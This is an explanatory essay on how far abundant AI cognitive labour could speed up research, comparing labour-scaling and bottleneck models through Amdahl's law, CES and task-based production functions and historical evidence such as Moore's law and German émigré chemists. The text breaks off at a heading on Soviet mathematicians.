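# How much abundant cognitive labour would speed up research, and how far experiments, human review and safety work would limit it

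## What the question asks and how a speed-up is counted

Economists and AI forecasters disagree about how much faster research would go if AI systems supplied almost unlimited cognitive labour. Cognitive labour means having ideas, designing studies, writing code, analysing results and writing them up, whether people or AI systems do it. Research also needs other things. Biologists need cells and animals, AI companies need computing power, drug developers need patients who will spend years in a trial, and somebody usually has to check a result before anyone relies on it. Forecasts range from a modest gain to a century of progress in a few years, and much of the spread comes from disagreement about how much these other needs limit research. AI research gets the most attention because better AI could do more of the research that improves it.

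*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replace each person at their company. Every copy has the skills of the original and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times its former cognitive labour. Computing power for experiments and for training new models keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has enough extra to run the copies. The researchers estimated that AI would then improve 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed that their estimates were highly uncertain.

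### The steps of a project

Following one project from start to finish shows where most of the factor of 900 is lost. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks, and his examples show how much these vary between fields. An economist who wants to use US administrative data thinks of a question and a statistical strategy, applies to the Census Bureau for approval, gets into a secure data centre, learns how the databases work, writes code, goes over the findings repeatedly, and takes the results through a disclosure process. An AI system might write the code in minutes, but the economist would still have to wait for the bureau to process the application. A team designing a cancer drug has to identify a mutation, work out how the relevant protein behaves, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound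 in cells, animals and people.

Most projects have some version of seven steps. The table below lists them with invented durations for a 100-day project. The right-hand column shows what happens if thinking becomes 30 times faster and nothing else changes.

| Step | Days before | Days with thinking 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | 5 | 0.2 |
| Design the study | 10 | 0.3 |
| Build it (here, write the code) | 30 | 1 |
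| Run the experiment | 30 | 30 |
| Interpret the results | 10 | 0.3 |
| Have people check the work | 10 | 10 |
| Put it to use for the first time | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 46.8 |

The project finishes 2.1 times as fast. Running, checking and handing over would still take 45 days even if thinking took no time, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.2 times.

That calculation leaves out the 30 copies, which can prepare further projects while the first experiment runs. Suppose the laboratory has one set of equipment, which each project occupies for 30 days. If the copies keep it in constant use, the laboratory finishes a project every 30 days instead of every 100. Results arrive 3.3 times as often, although each project still takes 47 days from start to finish.

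Cognitive labour may also shorten the experiment itself. It cannot make a cell divide sooner or a chip calculate faster, but it can reduce how much running a project needs. Forethought lists several ways: making every experiment as informative as today's best, removing subtle bugs beforehand, watching runs constantly and stopping hopeless ones early. If such measures halved the running time in the table, a project would take 32 days and the equipment could serve one every 15 days, nearly seven times the old rate. This assumes that the human checkers keep up. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how far clever planning can reduce the running time.

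### Four quantities that people confuse

Suppose a company adopts a much more modest tool that only writes code, but does so ten times as fast as its staff. The company could describe the benefit with four different numbers.

Measured by the time saved on a task, the speed-up is tenfold, because the build step falls from 30 days to 3. The labour multiplier is how many times faster all the researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Here it is about 2, because the thinking steps fall from 55 days to 28. The research speed-up, meaning how many times faster results arrive, is only 1.4, because the whole project falls from 100 days to 73. The pace at which the world benefits changes least. If another 1,000 days pass before most of the people who could use the result have it, the total wait falls from 1,100 days to 1,073, or about 2 per cent.

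All four numbers describe the same tool correctly, but it is a mistake to measure one and report it as another. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) mentions two figures about the AI company Anthropic that show the difference. In May 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code, the code that it accepts into its own systems. That figure is a share of one task, so it does not imply that progress is five times faster, even though people write only a fifth of the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had advanced in one year by about as much as they would previously have done in two. This estimate is much closer to a research speed-up, though METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI assistance.

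Software engineering shows the same gap on a larger scale. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, divides the job into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. In a conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. On that figure, the work would go 1.5 times faster if writing and debugging took no time. Narayanan thinks even this may be too high, because the deciding and delivering seem to expand as the coding shrinks.

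The labour multiplier has to cover quality as well as pace. An AI system with better research judgement, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, could save a team months without doing any single task faster, and the multiplier counts those months. Measuring the research speed-up also requires deciding what counts as a result. Counting papers is inadequate because output is visible at once, while its importance often becomes clear only years later. A laboratory can therefore easily increase its output without making more progress. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan pointed to what he calls the production-progress paradox: individual researchers have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed. Forecasters of AI research can partly avoid this problem by measuring what new systems can do. In biology or mathematics, they need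 another way to weigh a great discovery against a small one.

### More researchers or faster ones

Nine hundred copies working at human speed would supply as many hours of thought as 30 copies working 30 times faster, but the faster copies would get more done. A team that works ten times faster can do everything a team ten times as large can, by splitting its day into ten parts and taking the jobs in turn, but the larger team cannot always match the faster one because some work has to happen in order. A proof of ten steps, each of which needs a day and depends on the step before, takes ten days however many mathematicians are available, while a mathematician who thinks ten times as fast finishes it in one. Members of large teams also spend time telling each other what they have found, and some work on the same idea without knowing it.

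A larger team of people brings variety, because its members have different training and hunches. Copies of a single AI model may add little variety. Narayanan expects ideas to grow more alike as researchers come to rely on the same or similar models.

This is why the labour multiplier measures speed and is also called serial labour acceleration. Converting headcount into speed requires an assumption. If 30 times as many researchers achieve only what the original staff would achieve at 5 times their normal pace (the 5 is illustrative), the labour multiplier in the scenario is 5 times 30, or 150. So much of the 900 may be lost before experiments cause any delay.

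### Two models of research and their defenders

Two views of how more cognitive labour would affect research output recur throughout the debate. On the labour-scaling model, output keeps rising substantially as cognitive labour rises, even if laboratories, computers and everything else stay the same, because the extra thinking keeps finding ways to get more out of each experiment. On the bottleneck model, output soon stops rising because the inputs and steps that have not sped up limit it. Economists express this disagreement as a choice between formulas, but it does not depend on the mathematics.

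*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a strong case for large gains, based on growth rates. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. AI labour is still the smaller of the two, so its growth barely affects the total. Once it rivals the human contribution, the total will rise sharply, and the paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than ten years. The gains would be larger in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, and smaller in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. People who believe in bottlenecks can accept all of the growth in AI labour, which is the easier half of the argument to defend,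 and still deny that results will grow to match.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to find a position between the extremes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much one more unit of labour or capital is worth when other inputs are fixed; an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking the same about the "marginal returns to intelligence". He named five things that limit them:

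- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own rate and many experiments have to follow one another
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theories outnumber the measurements that could decide between them
- intrinsic complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead
- human constraints such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

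He argues that most of these limits loosen over time. With more intelligence available, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to find out, or build instruments to collect the missing data.

His forecast for biology was 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold research speed-up. He envisaged millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is far more cognitive labour than in the 900-fold scenario, so he was already assuming that bottlenecks would prevent nearly all of it from speeding up research.

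Amodei based his tenfold figure on where progress in biology comes from. He estimated that more than half of it comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but it took about 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once. The argument is suggestive, but discoveries tend to look overdue in hindsight, and Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess.

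He was also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both mean speeding up research by a factor of 100 or more. The difference is that over a decade, thousands of projects could run in parallel through many rounds of experiments. One year would allow very few rounds, so nearly everything would have to work the first time. A forecast of a speed-up therefore needs to include the period it covers.

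Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, argued that change will be much slower in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades. New methods have to become products, people and firms have to decide to use them, and their use has to spread through the economy. Each stage has a speed limit. Narayanan's published conversation with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, explains one such limit. The developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to let it fail in real conditions before they can fix it. Collecting these failures takes time, and people may not want to be affected by them.

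Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between how fast research moves and how fast the world benefits. Amodei's tenfold speed-up refers primarily to discoveries, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what happens after a discovery. A laboratory could make discoveries ten times faster while the world still took decades to use them. The two sides disagree directly about medicine, because Amodei forecasts cures as well as findings. Narayanan objects that the hard part of a new treatment is the clinical trial, which often needs thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Amodei replies, in effect, that trials are long largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a huge study can detect the benefit. Treatments with large effects move faster, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID won approval in nine months. The statistical point is sound, but the vaccines were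 one case in an emergency, and it is disputed whether AI would produce many treatments that strong.

Amodei has since put more emphasis on AI speeding up AI research. In 2024 he expected AI to help build better AI, but he wrote in a footnote that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine, because intelligence has diminishing returns. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had concluded that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states that the company has not reached that point. Amodei's view on medicine has hardly changed, and he still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to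 10 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main conclusion. Their restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. In July 2026 Narayanan added that the framework is right unless and until a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, makes future effects look very different from past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but still expects the economic effects to unfold over a couple of decades. In his September note he predicted that even if AI automated all the tasks in most cognitive jobs, there would be no sudden break, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

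He also thinks this human bottleneck is worth keeping because it leaves people in control. Amodei has come to want some delay too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

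## Choosing a formula for how labour combines with other inputs

To put numbers on the labour-scaling and bottleneck models, a forecaster needs a production function, which is a formula for calculating output from inputs. Economists developed most of these for factories and whole economies, and AI forecasters have borrowed them for research. Three quantities are enough to start with. L is cognitive labour, K is everything else that research uses (laboratories, chips, materials), and Y is the pace at which results arrive. Each is a multiple of its level before AI, so all three start at 1.

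In the scenario that Forethought put to AI researchers, L rises to 900 while computing power keeps growing. Under the harsher assumption that K stays at 1, the research speed-up can range from none to 900 times, depending on the formula.

### From proportional output to fixed proportions

The simplest formula is Y = L, so 900 times the labour gives 900 times the results. Few people would defend this for a biology laboratory, but people use it whenever they multiply the number of AI researchers by their speed and call the product a research speed-up.

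The Cobb–Douglas function, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who tested it on economic data from the 1920s onwards, gives the other inputs a part:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the other inputs, and labour has weight 1 − α. With equal weights α is 0.5, and if K stays at 1, output is the square root of labour, so labour of 900 gives output of 30. Every doubling of labour multiplies output by about 1.4, so output can rise without limit, but each tenfold gain in output takes 100 times the labour.

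Most of the dispute about bottlenecks uses a more general formula with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) controls how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted average, and the inputs replace each other perfectly. As ρ falls, the smaller input counts for more. When ρ is −1, the formula is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller input.

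The Minneapolis Fed's lecture notes, *The CES Production Functions*, treat Cobb–Douglas as the special case where ρ is 0. Setting ρ to 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so we use values very near 0 instead. L^ρ is then almost exactly 1 + ρ × ln L, where ln is the natural logarithm. With K at 1, the weighted average is about 1 + ρ × (1 − α) × ln L, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives about L^(1 − α), as in Cobb–Douglas.

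At the opposite extreme, as ρ approaches minus infinity, Y approaches whichever of K and L is smaller. This limit is called the fixed-proportions or Leontief function, after the economist Wassily Leontief. If every biologist needs a microscope and there are no spare microscopes, hiring more biologists does not increase output.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If AI labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to chips, a laboratory that is free to adjust will raise its ratio of labour to chips by σ per cent. If σ is 0, it keeps the old ratio because extra labour would be useless without extra chips. If σ is 1, it buys just enough extra labour to keep the division of its budget unchanged.

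### Nine hundred times the labour

With equal weights, K at 1 and ρ at −0.2, research goes about ten times faster. Raising 900 to the power −0.2 gives 0.257, and the average of 1 and 0.257 is 0.628. Raising 0.628 to the power −5, which undoes the first step, gives the speed-up of 10.2.

As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards 0 and the average falls towards 0.5. Since 0.5 to the power −5 is 32, output approaches 32 times its old pace but never passes it, however many researchers AI supplies and however clever they are. Output has such a ceiling whenever ρ is negative, but not when ρ is 0 or above.

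The table gives the same calculation for other formulas. It also includes a labour multiplier of 150, from the earlier example in which much of the 900 was lost.

| Formula | ρ | σ | Speed-up with 900 times the labour | Speed-up with 150 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to labour | not applicable | not applicable | 900 | 150 | none |
| Cobb–Douglas | 0 | 1 | 30 | 12 | none |
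| CES | −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 6.7 | 32 |
| CES | −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CES (harmonic mean) | −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Fixed proportions | minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ceiling can be a poor guide to what a given amount of labour achieves. When ρ is −1, nine times the labour reaches 90 per cent of the ceiling. When ρ is −0.2, reaching half of the ceiling takes nearly 14,000 times the labour, and reaching 90 per cent takes about 230 million times. Somebody who expects a 900-fold increase in labour should therefore forecast a speed-up of about 10 when ρ is −0.2, although the ceiling is 32.

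The ceiling also depends on the stock of equipment. In all of these formulas, doubling both inputs doubles output, so twice as many chips would raise a ceiling of 32 to 64. Over several years, growth in equipment may matter as much as the value of ρ.

The weights matter too. With equal weights, 1 per cent more labour initially raises output by half a per cent whatever the value of ρ, which only determines how quickly that benefit fades. If ρ is −0.2, lowering labour's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the ceiling from 32 to 6, while raising it to 0.7 increases the ceiling to about 410. Forecasters argue much more about ρ than about the weights, although a plausible change in either can change the answer by a factor of ten.

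### How far the formula can stretch

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the CES formula to make the case for strong bottlenecks, then argues against relying on it. The paper reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital in the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, those values give a ceiling of roughly 2 to 100. Estimates for AI research itself are separate and much newer.

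Most of the economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. When labour doubles, Cobb–Douglas gives a speed-up of 1.41, ρ = −0.2 gives 1.40 and ρ = −1 gives 1.33. An economist with noisy data would struggle to tell these apart. At 900 times the labour, the same three formulas give speed-ups of 30, 10 and 2. Even a perfect measurement over the small range would not show which of these to expect, because the elasticity may not stay constant over a range hundreds of times wider. Economists assume that it does because this makes the mathematics convenient.

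Estimates also tend to rise when economists look at longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested a reason, which Forethought takes up. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers cannot do much with them at first, but over time its managers find methods that suit the new mix. ρ is well below 0 in the short run and about 0 in the long run. Forethought adds that AI systems thinking very fast might find such methods in days or weeks. That is plausible for redesigning experiments or rewriting code, but a method that needs a new instrument would have to wait for someone to build it.

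A reader commenting on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* raises a different problem. Imagine a company with all of today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. If Bob put equal weights and ρ = −0.4 into the formula, he would conclude that unlimited superhuman help could speed up his work only about sixfold. This is absurd, because an ordinary AI company with the same chips is already far more than six times faster than Bob.

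The note's author replied that equal weights would be wrong for Bob. He has more chips than he can use, so extra labour would be worth a great deal to him and extra chips almost nothing. If his company is modelled as a normal one, with equal weights, whose labour has been cut by a factor of 1,000, labour's effective weight becomes 94 per cent, and unlimited labour would speed up his work about 1,200 times. The formula still works, but only if the forecaster sets the weights according to what is scarce now. The author defends equal weights for AI companies by arguing that they pay very high prices for both top researchers and chips, which they would not do if either had stopped being useful.

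The comment also points out that the formula is symmetric. If ρ is negative, research progress would also hit a ceiling with unlimited chips and the same staff. Anyone who believes that more chips would always help but more thinking would soon stop helping needs a different formula.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers faced the same issue in the 1960s, when they were deciding whether to join many processors together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions a typical computer executed were for managing data, or "housekeeping". These instructions seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors would not help with them. A specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

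The paper contained no equations. The usual version of Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1/(s + p/N)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on steps that do not get faster, p is the remaining share, and N is how many times faster the other steps become. For the earlier 100-day project, s is 0.45, p is 0.55 and N is 30, which gives the speed-up of 2.1. As N grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/s, or 2.2.

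Amdahl's law is the CES formula with ρ at −1 and the shares of time as weights. The harmonic mean gives a ceiling of 2 in the table because it describes a project that spends half its time thinking and half waiting. Nobody has to estimate ρ in this case, because it follows from adding up days, provided that the steps happen one after another and each contains the same work as before.

The second condition often fails, as Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, showed with a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories. The team ran three engineering simulations in which between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the work was sequential. On those figures, Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times. The team achieved 1,016 to 1,021 times. People who get a faster computer rarely run the old problem on it. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and nearly all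 of this extra work can run in parallel while the sequential part stays the same length. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how much more work the machine could do in it:

scaled speed-up = s′ + p′ × N

The prime marks show that s′ and p′ are shares of time on the fast machine. A laboratory could apply the same idea by keeping its month-long experiment and analysing the results 900 times as thoroughly. If half its time still went on analysis, it would do about 450 times as much work in total.

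This is close to the labour-scaling model, and it identifies a weakness in applying Amdahl's law to research. But it measures the amount of work done, whereas a research speed-up should be measured by results. An engineer can benefit from a finer grid, up to a point, but the nine-hundredth analysis of one dataset is unlikely to teach a biologist as much as the first.

### Jones's model of tasks

Benjamin Jones built his model of research out of tasks, some for people and some for machines. Machines include AI but also telescopes, centrifuges and everything else of that kind. Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up a field:

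- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines perform.
- M is how productive the machines are at those tasks, averaged over all of them.
- θ (theta) is the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. It works as ρ does in the CES formula, and Jones assumes that it is negative.

In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gave the extreme case of a rocket without an engine, which will not fly however good its other thousand parts are. He thinks most research is less extreme and close to θ = −1, the harmonic mean. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. That study measured how the contributions of different people combine, so applying the result to machines assumes that their contributions combine in the same way.

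Jones also gives the example of statistical software, which does in seconds calculations that would take an economist a lifetime. Analysing data is a large part of an economist's job, yet economics has not visibly advanced at anything like that rate. This supports strong bottlenecks, but because the example covers the automation of only one task, it is weaker evidence about a technology that could take over most research tasks.

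In Jones's model, a small improvement in machines raises the rate of progress by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 million a year, including $1 million on machines. If the machines improve by 1 per cent, the laboratory can get the same work from them for about $10,000 less, which is a third of 1 per cent of its budget. Progress at any moment in the model is proportional to the budget, so spending the saving on research raises the rate of progress by a third of 1 per cent. In the United States and other rich countries, pay takes about two thirds of research spending, so one third is roughly the right figure for machines. The true share for AI is lower, because the remaining third includes buildings and materials.

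The rule overstates the effect of large improvements. If machines become 100 times better, it suggests that research speeds up by a factor of 4.6, whereas Jones's full formula gives about 2.0 when θ is −1. The full formula gives a lower figure because, as machines get better and cheaper, the laboratory spends more of its budget on the people who have become the bottleneck. Once machines are 100 times better, they take only about 5 per cent of the budget, so improving them further would hardly help.

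### When AI's tasks become free

Suppose 100 researchers divide their time equally among ten tasks, so that each task gets the work of ten people. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and does them instantly at no cost. All 100 researchers move to the tenth task, which now gets ten times as much work.

Under fixed proportions, output depends only on the scarcest task, so research goes 10 times faster. Under the harmonic mean, it goes 100 times faster. The nine tasks with infinite output have reciprocals of 0, and the tenth, with an output of 10, has a reciprocal of 0.1. The average of the ten reciprocals is 0.01, and the reciprocal of that is 100.

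The general formula comes from the same steps. A share γ of the tasks has infinite output, which becomes 0 when raised to a negative power. In the remaining share, 1 − γ, people concentrate on fewer tasks, so the output of each rises to 1/(1 − γ). The average is (1 − γ) × (1/(1 − γ))^θ, which simplifies to (1 − γ)^(1 − θ). Raising this to the power 1/θ gives:

speed-up = (1 − γ)^((1 − θ)/θ)

If γ is 0.9 and θ is −1, the exponent is −2 and the speed-up is 100. As θ approaches minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1 and the speed-up approaches 10. Jones's equation for the rate of progress gives the same speed-ups if people initially do every task and M then becomes infinite.

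Jones's own examples start from a different position, in which machines already do half of the tasks and account for a third of spending. The following figures all assume that θ is −1. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took over no new ones, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast. If the infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the speed-up would rise to 4 times, and if they took over 90 per cent, it would rise to 225 times.

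The last figure is larger than the 100 calculated above because it multiplies two gains. Automating 90 per cent of the human tasks contributes a factor of 100, and perfecting the tasks machines already do, including those of telescopes and centrifuges, contributes a further factor of 2.25. AI could not perfect all of those machine tasks by thinking, so 100 is the more relevant number, though it still requires AI to be infinitely good at every task it takes over.

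In this model, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones calculates that a tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of the tasks that people now do, even if the machines are infinitely good. If machines took over 60 per cent of the tasks, they would have to be about 100 times as productive as they are now. At 80 per cent, they would have to be only ten times as productive. Automation also brings little if the machines are barely worth using. If every task went to a machine that cost as much as the person it replaced, the rate of progress would not change.

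### Why Jones's ceilings are higher

In Jones's model with θ = −1, making half of all tasks free gives a speed-up of 4. The CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −1 gives a ceiling of 2. The results differ, although the calculations look the same, because people in Jones's model move to the remaining tasks, whereas K is fixed in the CES calculation.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) derived the formula for the case where no inputs move between tasks. If a group of tasks accounts for a share S of all costs and becomes free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − S))^(σ/(1 − σ)). They apply this to the whole economy, supposing that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and AI does all of it with infinite productivity. GDP would then rise by 14 per cent if σ is 0.25, by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its former level if σ is 0.75.

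In Benjamin Jones's formula the exponent is 1/(1 − σ), which makes the result 1/(1 − S) times as large. That factor is the gain from moving people and money to the remaining tasks. The next table shows its size for tasks that people did before AI made them free.

| θ | Half of tasks free, people stay | Half of tasks free, people move | 90% of tasks free, people stay | 90% of tasks free, people move |
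|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 | 64 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Minus infinity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The figures for θ = −0.2 and 90 per cent are too large to be credible forecasts. They result from assuming both infinite productivity and weak bottlenecks, and no data come near that range.

Moving people to the remaining tasks works when those are tasks that people do. If AI writes all the code and drafts all the papers, programmers can help to check results. But if the remaining task is to run experiments on the only suitable machine, 90 spare researchers cannot increase the number it can run. Jones fixes his laboratory's budget but lets it divide the money as it likes, so it could buy a second machine with the money it saves. That takes time, and it assumes that prices stay the same, which Jones justifies by noting that research is only about 3 per cent of the economy.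 The assumption is reasonable for salaries and ordinary equipment, but much less so for advanced chips if every AI company tries to buy more at once.

Jones also assumes that a researcher is equally productive at every task. But a programmer may need years of training before taking over from a pathologist, and ten people checking one proof will not finish ten times as fast as one person. His ceilings therefore apply to a field that has had time to retrain its people and reorganise its work. The columns where people keep their current tasks are more realistic for the first months after a sudden improvement in AI.

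### Matching the formula to the situation

Amdahl's law is the natural choice for estimating how long a single project will take, because a forecaster can time the steps instead of guessing an elasticity. It becomes unreliable once researchers redesign the project to need less waiting. Fixed proportions suit a step that no amount of planning can shorten, such as a required five-year follow-up of patients. The proportional formula is most accurate where thinking is almost the only input and the work divides easily, as when mathematicians work on many unrelated problems at once.

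The CES formula with K fixed and ρ below 0 suits a laboratory or company that must work with its existing equipment for a year or so. If the equipment is growing, K should grow too. Jones's model is better when people still do an important part of the work and can change jobs. Cobb–Douglas becomes easier to defend over decades, when whole fields can invent new methods and build the equipment for them.

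Many real cases need two formulas together. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the cognitive tasks at an AI company for free, and the staff move to the other 10 per cent. With θ at −1, Jones's model gives a 100-fold increase in effective cognitive labour. The company's chips have not changed, so in the CES formula L is 100 and K is 1. With equal weights, research goes 10 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas, 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, and twice as fast if ρ is −1.

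## Checking the formula against periods when researchers became more numerous

Many fields have gained researchers, some gradually and some within a few years, though none has ever received 900 times its usual cognitive labour. Economists have studied several of these increases closely enough for a forecaster to compare the results with the predictions of the labour-scaling and bottleneck models.

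### Eighty years of growing effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for cases where they could measure both the research done on a problem and the progress made on it. They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the rate of progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the doubling time would have fallen from two years to about six weeks.

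Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn and soybean seed grew more than 20-fold from 1969 to 2009, but yields did not rise any faster, and research productivity for crops fell by about 5 per cent a year. Each clinical trial on cancer published in 1985 was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one year, although research productivity for cancer had risen in the decade before 1985. Across the US economy, research effort has grown more than 20-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster. According to the blog Nintil, a later study by Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States, with similar results.

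These figures rule out the simplest labour-scaling model, in which 18 times the effort brings 18 times the progress, but they do not necessarily support the bottleneck model. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers, so their figure for researchers also includes spending on laboratories and machines. If spending on equipment grew as fast as spending on people, then both L and K rose 18-fold, and every formula in the previous section predicts 18 times the output, whatever the value of ρ. In that case, a shortage of equipment relative to people cannot explain the steady pace.

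A better explanation is diminishing returns. Researchers make the easier advances first, and each further one takes more work. More expensive experiments may be part of the reason, since a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, and harder thinking may be too, but the data do not separate the two effects.

Diminishing returns still matter a great deal to a forecast. A common way to model them is:

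growth rate of technology = c × S/A^β

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, c is a constant, and β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 for the US economy, which means that each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain about 8.6 times as hard. Suppose S suddenly rises 900-fold and stays there, with equipment rising to match. Taking the historical growth in research effort of 4.3 per cent a year as the baseline, the formula gives 86 years' worth of normal progress in the first year but only 139 years' worth over ten years. The average research speed-up therefore falls from 86-fold over the first year to 14-fold over the full ten.

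Amodei expected the reverse, that gains could be larger over a decade than in a single year, because experiments that build on one another take time. The formula leaves out this delay, while Amodei gives little weight to ideas running out. A forecaster who thinks both matter should expect research to speed up slowly at first, then sharply, and then to slow down.

### Chemists who fled Germany

A sudden arrival of researchers is a better test than a gradual increase, because there is less time for everything else to change. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the removal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff. By 1941 the universities of Germany and Austria had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, and 26 of the 93 later worked in the United States.

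*German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compares US patents from 1920 to 1970 in 60 Patent Office technology classes in which the émigrés held patents with those in 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. The count excludes the émigrés' own patents.

Based on headcount alone, both models would have predicted almost no effect, because 210,000 American inventors had already patented in these classes before 1933. But patents by US inventors rose from 149 per class per year to 287 in the émigrés' classes, and only from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. After allowing for the age of each class and other differences, Moser and colleagues estimated the gain at 75 patents per class per year, or 31 per cent of the average in the comparison classes.

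The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to boom. To check this, the economists used the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to guess which American fields would flourish. This method gave a larger gain, of 71 per cent. The difference suggests that émigrés often ended up in weaker fields, which fits historical accounts of antisemitism in American universities and companies. However, when the economists assumed that each class would have continued its own earlier trend, many of the estimates for individual years were no longer statistically significant.

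Inventors already active in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. The gain came from newcomers. About 58 more people entered each class every year, an increase of 35 per cent, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. For example, the 47 people who shared patents with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards.

This is good evidence that a few people with new knowledge can raise a field's output far out of proportion to their number. It is weaker evidence for the labour-scaling model, because the newcomers presumably had funded laboratories to work in. Some of the newcomers might also have invented things in other fields if the émigrés had never come, in which case the country as a whole gained less than 31 per cent.

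### Mathematicians who left the Soviet Union
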